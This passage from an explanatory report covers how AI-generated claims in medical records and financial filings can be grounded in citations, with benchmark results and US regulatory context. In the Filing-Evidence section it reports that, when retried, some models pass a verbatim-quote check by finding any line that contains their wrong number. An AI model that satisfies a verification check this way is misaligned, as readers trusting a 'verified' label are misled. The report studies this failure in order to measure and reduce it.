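| Sentences | 84.7 | 92.7 | 92 |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but their comparison favours VeriFact in two ways. VeriFact's 92.7% is for sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% is for single claims. VeriFact's figure also measures agreement with a label based mostly on a majority vote, which smooths out individual mistakes, whereas the clinicians' figure measures agreement with one another.

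The rate at which pairs of clinicians disagreed gives an estimate of how often each clinician agreed with the majority. When one of three clinicians dissents, two of the three possible pairs disagree. If 11.5% of pairs disagree on single claims, one clinician dissents on about 17% of claims, so each clinician dissents on about 6% and agrees with the majority on about 94%. This estimate is slightly high because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority. It also ignores cases where all three differed. VeriFact looks comparable to a clinician on sentences and probably somewhat worse on single claims.

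Overall agreement also hides how hard it is to identify errors. Agreement was only 34% on claims from model-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported". When two of three clinicians choose the same label and the third differs, one of the three possible pairs agrees, or about 33%, so the three seldom all chose "not supported". A hospital that audits summaries should expect its reviewers to disagree about possible errors, the claims that matter most, and needs a rule for settling those disagreements.

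VeriFact can't detect when a summary omits something important. It also can't confirm facts that a doctor learned at the bedside and never wrote down. Partly for this reason, it did worse on summaries written by doctors. Even with the two negative labels merged, its agreement on single claims was 79.2%.

### Copied notes, changed doses, negations and dates

A citation can open the right patient's record, show the right words and still mislead. The table gives four invented examples.

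| Hazard | What the record contains | Wrong claim | What the reader also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied note | "Kidney function normal", written on Monday and pasted into Thursday's note | Kidney function was normal on Thursday. | The date of the original text and Thursday's test result |
| Changed dose | An order for 5 mg on admission and one for 2.5 mg the next day | The patient takes 5 mg. | The latest order and the record of doses given |
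| Negated finding | "Denies chest pain, fever or cough" | The patient had a fever. | The whole sentence |
| Relative date | "Started warfarin two weeks ago", in a note from March 1 | On March 20, the patient had been taking warfarin for two weeks. | The date of the note |

Copying is the hardest of these to notice because it makes a claim look better supported. If staff paste Monday's sentence into the next three notes, a search finds four notes that agree, but only one person made the observation. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their system, VeriFact, treats everything in the record as true, including errors that staff corrected in later notes. VeriFact agreed with clinicians more often when it could also search earlier hospital stays, so ignoring old notes isn't a good solution. A builder could instead group near-identical passages, show the earliest date, and put the latest test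 result beside them.

Splitting a summary into claims can also create errors involving negation. One summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, and then several conditions they had ruled out. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye that a heart ultrasound cannot detect.

The scoring rule in *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) catches some of these mistakes. It counts a claim as supported only if the evidence comes from the right patient and hospital visit and fits the claim's timing. The 5 mg order would therefore fail as evidence for the current dose, even though it is a real order for that patient.

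In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), reviewers of answers about cancer patients distinguished three causes of failed citations: the model had the relevant document but ignored or misread it, the search missed the document, or the record didn't contain the information. A builder needs to know which cause applies, because a better search fixes only the second.

### The legal test for independent review

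In the United States, showing the basis for a recommendation can determine whether software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and requires its clearance or approval for many of them before sale. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Under the U.S. Code (title 21, section 360j(o)(1)(E)), a software function isn't a device if its intended use meets four conditions:

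1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

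FDA gives its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. The agency issued a revised version on January 6 and replaced it on January 29 to make a minor correction.

To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it did in testing. The output should also include relevant patient information and note anything missing. One FDA example is software that lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria, and reports any missing inputs. A system that did this for the antibiotic would have to show the eGFR of 22 beside the limit of 30.

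A link to a source isn't enough to meet the condition. In one FDA example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of studies fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. In another, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because it doesn't reveal which variables most influenced its recommendations. That example suggests that a post-hoc citation may fall short, because it doesn't show what led to the recommendation.

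FDA also considers urgent decisions incompatible with independent review, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for it. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it cites every note it used. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, explains that FDA moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and that the agency still hasn't clarified when a decision is time-critical.

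A specific instruction such as "Give 500 mg twice a day" can fail the third condition, because the software is supposed to inform a clinician's judgement rather than direct it. However, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that makes recommendations to patients doesn't qualify for the exclusion.

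*Regulating the drafting fiction* examines documents about AI scribes, a related product that drafts medical notes from consultations. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns that scribes can fabricate diagnoses and holds clinicians responsible for the accuracy of the notes. Its guidance covers professional practice, whereas the US test determines what counts as a device. The US test requires software to make review possible, whether or not clinicians carry it out, while the Australian guidance expects clinicians to check the notes even if the software makes this hard.

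### Whether clinicians open and use citations

No published experiment seems to have measured both how often clinicians open citations in ordinary work and whether doing so helps them catch errors. The closest studies each cover part of the question.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw a model's answer with its cited texts, judged whether each text supported it, and decided whether to change their own. The model made physicians more accurate but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. This false reliance is worrying because they had the cited texts in front of them. They had to rate every text before continuing, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have opened one by choice.

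*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* reports that physicians' satisfaction with answers to complex medical questions didn't correlate with objective measures of citation quality. The researchers conclude that hospitals shouldn't depend on physicians to catch bad information in such answers. However, satisfaction doesn't measure whether physicians checked the citations, and a physician may like a useful answer while knowing that its references are poor.

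Results for patient records are a little more encouraging. In a pilot for *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians reviewed heart failure patients' records using summaries that linked key details to the original notes. Those who relied more on the summaries tended to work faster without losing accuracy. But the physicians chose how much to use the summaries, so the frequent users may already have been faster readers, and the links may not have helped.

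*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) reports a usability study of a design in which clinicians click a sentence in a summary to see its source. The sessions took place between November 2023 and January 2024. The study was formative, meant to help designers improve the product, so it can't establish how many errors clinicians would catch on a busy ward.

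Interviews suggest that some doctors check the source more than the claim. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, family doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they reread answers, challenged the model and relied on intuition. Some also looked at the references, mainly to see whether the sources were reliable. A doctor who checked only the source's reliability would accept the 500 mg dose, because it comes from the hospital's own guideline.

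## Financial reports and filings

Financial answers are often numbers that appear nowhere in the source, so a citation can't highlight them. Analysts calculate a profit margin or a debt ratio, for example, from several figures. In *FINANCEBENCH* (2023), Islam, Kannappan and colleagues sorted 8,908 questions about company filings by the work they required. Two-thirds involved calculating or comparing numbers, and 28% required only finding information. Most of the questions came from templates, so these shares are only a rough guide to what analysts ask.

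The same item can also appear in several versions. US public companies file an annual report (form 10-K) and quarterly reports (form 10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company's profit for 2025 can appear in a press release, the annual report, an amended version of that report and, as a comparison figure, the next year's report. *FinSAgent* (2026) adds that the evidence for one answer may be scattered across tables, footnotes and management's discussion, while nearly identical standard text recurs across companies and years. A search can therefore return a sentence that matches the question but comes from the wrong year.

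### A ratio on either side of the cap

Suppose the borrower in the loan agreement is a public company, and clause 1.1 defines its debt as borrowings minus cash. Its annual report for 2025 gives borrowings of $1,240 million, cash of $310 million and annual earnings of $265 million. The finance director asks whether the company met the ordinary cap of 3.50 at year end.

net debt / earnings = (1,240 − 310) / 265 = 930 / 265 = 3.51

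The answer is no. In June, the company files an amended report that restates its earnings as $268 million. The ratio becomes 930 / 268 = 3.47, and the answer changes to yes.

If the system answers "3.47 (annual report)", a director who opens the original report will calculate 3.51 and conclude that the system was wrong. A usable citation gives the formula and each input, along with the filing and date each input came from.

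| Part of the answer | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowings | $1,240 million on December 31, 2025 | Annual report filed February 20, 2026, balance sheet |
| Cash | $310 million on December 31, 2025 | Annual report filed February 20, 2026, balance sheet |
| Earnings as first reported | $265 million for 2025 | Annual report filed February 20, 2026, income statement |
| Earnings as restated | $268 million for 2025 | Amended report filed June 12, 2026, income statement |
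| Formula | (borrowings − cash) / earnings | Loan agreement, clauses 1.1 and 7.2(a) |

The system should also explain which earnings figure the loan agreement uses. The agreement might apply the cap to a ratio calculated from the figures available at the time or from corrected ones. If it doesn't specify which, the answer should give both ratios.

A footnote can change the answer again, even though every number in the table still matches its source. Suppose the company discloses in a note to the balance sheet that $60 million of its cash is collateral it can't spend, and clause 1.1 counts only freely available cash. Net debt is then 1,240 − 250 = $990 million, and the ratio is 3.69 even with the restated earnings.

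Rounding also matters when the margin is this small. If the company rounds to whole millions, earnings of "265" could be anything from 264.5 to 265.5. Allowing the same rounding error in borrowings and cash puts the original ratio between 3.499 and 3.520, so the company may have met the cap even before the restatement. Checking this would require its unrounded accounts.

The calculation gets longer if the director asks about the end of September, because the filings don't usually give earnings for the last four quarters as a single figure. The analyst takes the last full year, adds the first nine months of this year and subtracts the first nine months of last year. If those figures are 268, 214 and 201, the result is 281, and the analyst has to cite all three. Quarterly reports often print three-month and nine-month figures side by side, so it's easy to take one from the wrong column.

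### FinanceBench and its 2023 results

Islam and colleagues built FinanceBench with finance specialists to test whether models could answer an analyst's questions from real filings. It has 10,231 questions about 40 companies and 361 filings released between 2015 and 2023. Each question comes with an answer, the text needed to verify it and a page number. Annotators were not required to explain how they calculated an answer, so the evidence for a ratio may not include its formula.

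The researchers tested the models of the time on 150 of the questions and graded the answers by hand.

| Model and what it received | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, search across all filings | 19 | 13 | 68 |
| Llama 2, search across all filings | 19 | 70 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, search within the right filing | 50 | 11 | 39 |
| Claude 2, the whole filing | 76 | 21 | 3 |
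| GPT-4 Turbo, the whole filing | 79 | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, only the pages with the evidence | 85 | 15 | 0 |

In the paper's headline result, GPT-4 Turbo failed on 81% of the questions, mostly by refusing to answer. Llama 2 answered the same share correctly but answered 70% incorrectly, which is far worse for a reader who doesn't check. GPT-4 Turbo still got 15% wrong when given the right pages, so finding the evidence was only part of the problem.

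The researchers did not score citations. They used the recorded evidence to supply pages for the last row, and they marked a correct answer wrong if its reasoning contradicted that evidence.

These failure rates are out of date. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that the filings behind the 150 questions average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens. Islam and colleagues had to shorten some filings to fit the context windows of 2023 models, but the average filing takes up only about a ninth of GPT-5.5's. Researchers still use the questions, for example with GPT-5.4 in *Bad Genius* (2026). New scores are hard to compare with the old ones because *AgenticRAG* uses a model judge along with manual review, and because newer models may have seen the public questions in training.

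### Citing a block on the page

*FinRAGBench-V* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) scores citations. Its 1,394 questions, in Chinese and English, are about images of pages from financial statements, research reports and similar documents. A model receives the ten pages that a search ranks highest, answers the question, and draws rectangles around the paragraphs, charts or tables it used. GPT-4o then judges whether the cited pages are enough to support the answer, and separately whether the cited blocks are enough.

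The table shows some of the results for the English questions.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Cited pages support the answer (%) | Cited blocks support the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69 | 75 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 | 80 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 90 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 | 90 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38 | 68 | 40 |

All five models were better at citing pages than blocks. These models are old, and the later CiteVQA results are a better guide to how well models locate evidence.

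The citation scores measure whether the cited pages support the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. GPT-4o answered 43% of the questions correctly, but its cited pages counted as sufficient for 90% of its answers. At least 47% of its answers were therefore wrong but still passed the page check. The judge's prompt may explain part of this, because it contains the answer and the images but not the question. Without the question, the judge could pass an answer that gives last year's profit as this year's, because the number is on the cited page. Calculated answers cause the opposite problem, because a figure such as 3.51 doesn't appear on any page and the judge has to infer which calculation produced it.

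The benchmark also depends heavily on GPT-4o, which drafted the questions (people then filtered them), graded the answers, judged the citations and was one of the models tested. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ratings of citations from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The correlation was 0.68 when GPT-4o received only the cited blocks, cropped from the page, and 0.12 when it received the whole page with those blocks outlined in red. A correlation of 0.68 may be enough to rank systems whose scores are far apart, but not to decide whether a particular citation is good.

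### Checking quotes without a model judge

Newer benchmarks record the evidence in more detail. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) has 2,026 research tasks over 1,009 financial documents, and stores evidence and notes on the reasoning with each reference answer. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) presents Filing-Evidence, a benchmark that uses software instead of a model as the judge. Nandula built it from 90 recent filings by 45 large US companies and tested ten small open models on 1,000 questions. Each question came with three pages.

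The model has to return a number, its scale (such as millions), the page and a word-for-word quote. The software checks that the page was one of the three, that the quote appears on it and that the quote contains the number. An answer counts as correct only if it passes these checks and matches the answer key. For 125 of the questions, the figure is not on the three pages, so the model should answer "not found".

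The table shows how five of the models did on the other 875 questions. The columns on wrong answers are derived from Nandula's counts.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong share of answers that passed (%) | Correct with more reasoning (%) | Wrong share with more reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7 | 5 | 74.6 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4 | 15 | 80.7 | 7 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3 | 9 | 81.3 | 5 |
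| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9 | 15 | 82.3 | 8 |
| Phi-4 | 57.3 | 23 | – | – |

The wrong share matters most to a reader who sees a "quote verified" label. With Phi-4, nearly one in four answers with that label would be wrong. Reasoning roughly halved that share for the four models in the table that offer it, but across the benchmark it made the output 8 to 67 times as long. Qwen3.5-9B gave fewer correct answers with reasoning, largely because it reached the length limit on 180 questions and produced no usable answer on 88 of them.

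Across the ten models without extra reasoning, 57% of the wrong answers that passed had the wrong scale or unit. Another 30% took a figure from the wrong column of the right line, and 13% concerned the wrong item. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, which was 3,145. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which contains four figures, but answered −2,874. The answer passed because the quote was genuine and contained that number.

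Asking a model to try again after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models it significantly increased that number. Of the 177 answers that Phi-4 retried, 16 became wrong answers that passed, because a model can satisfy the check by finding some line that contains its wrong number. A builder who adds retries should therefore count these errors as well as the correct answers.

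Nandula suggests requiring models to quote the column heading and the statement of units as well. That would help with most of these errors, though for 30 of the questions the scale doesn't appear on the page with the evidence. The results come from small models that already had the right page, so they are weak evidence about frontier models or about search. An AI assistant carried out the quality review.

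### Tags as addresses for single figures

The answer key for Filing-Evidence came from the filings themselves. The SEC requires public companies to label the figures in their financial statements and notes in a format called inline XBRL. "Inline" means that the labels are part of the web page people read. A reader sees "310", and software sees a tag like this:

| Part of the tag | Content for the cash figure |
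|---|---|
| Item | Cash and cash equivalents |
| Company and date | The borrower, on December 31, 2025 |
| Breakdown | None, so the figure covers the whole company |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Scale | Millions, so "310" means $310,000,000 |
| Precision | Rounded to the nearest million |

A tag is a better way to cite a number than a rectangle on a page, because it identifies one number and records what the number means. Software could compare the unit and period in a model's answer with those in the tag. In principle, this could catch the two kinds of error that made up 87% of the wrong answers Nandula's checks missed. Nandula used the tags only for grading and didn't test them as citations.

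A citation should store the SEC's number for the filing along with the tag, because the tag alone isn't enough to identify a figure. The tags for earnings of 265 and 268 have the same item, company and period, and differ only in the filing they come from. A database that keeps only the latest value would lose the original figure, and nobody could then reconstruct why the company had reported a ratio of 3.51.

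Many figures have no tag. The tagging requirement doesn't cover most of management's discussion, ordinary press releases or loan agreements, and private companies that don't file with the SEC have no tags. Lenders often define earnings as profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, with further adjustments. Companies usually report that number outside the financial statements, so the system would have to calculate it from tagged components and cite each one, as it would for a ratio such as 3.47. Companies also choose their own tags and sometimes invent new ones, so a tag can be wrong or hard to compare with another company's. It is best to keep the page as well as the tag, so that a person can check the figure in its table and read the footnotes.

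### What the rules require

The consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that listed academic works that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Looking up the references would have exposed both problems.

Some professional rules require figures to have a traceable basis. Others require firms to keep records or supervise staff, which doesn't guarantee that anyone can trace a figure to its source.

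| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Is a traceable basis mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB standards AS 1105 and AS 1215 | Auditors of US public companies | Sufficient, relevant and reliable evidence, and a record of the work | Yes |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | US brokers | Records of the sources of statistical tables and charts in many communications | Yes, for those items |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers | Copies of business communications | No, only the record |
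| FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokers | A system for supervising staff | No, not for each figure |
| Model risk guidance (April 2026) | Mainly large US banks | Testing, documentation and review of models | No |
| OCC examiner framework (November 2026) | Banks that the OCC supervises | Points for examiners to consider | No |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the strictest of these requirements. Under AS 1215, the audit file must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. It must also show who did the work and who reviewed it. A model's statement that the ratio is 3.47 wouldn't meet that standard without the inputs and the calculation. AS 1105 treats original documents as more reliable than digitized copies, whose reliability depends on controls over the conversion. An auditor who relies on parsed text therefore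 has a professional reason to check it against the original page.

Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep copies of their business communications for at least three years. If a broker emails a client the ratio of 3.47, the firm has to keep the email, but the rule doesn't require it to add the filings behind the number. If the same figure appears in a chart in a public brochure, Rule 2210, from the brokers' regulator FINRA, requires a record of the chart's source. FINRA's rule on research reports requires firms to have policies reasonably designed to ensure that the reports' facts rest on reliable information. A firm could comply without citing a passage for every claim.

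In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The guidance describes good practice, such as having independent experts challenge a model and documenting its limitations, but sets no enforceable standards. It excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, and it excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. It would therefore not cover a language model that extracts a borrower's figures or a spreadsheet that divides them. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for such tools.

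In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to fill part of that gap. OCC (2026) lists 16 areas for examiners to consider when a bank uses generative AI or agents, including documentation and whether others can audit the system. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may consider tracking where data comes from and having a person approve an output before it is used. The law firm notes that the framework creates no new enforceable requirements. Neither document therefore obliges a bank to keep the inputs behind a borrower's ratio, although the Federal Reserve and the other agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.
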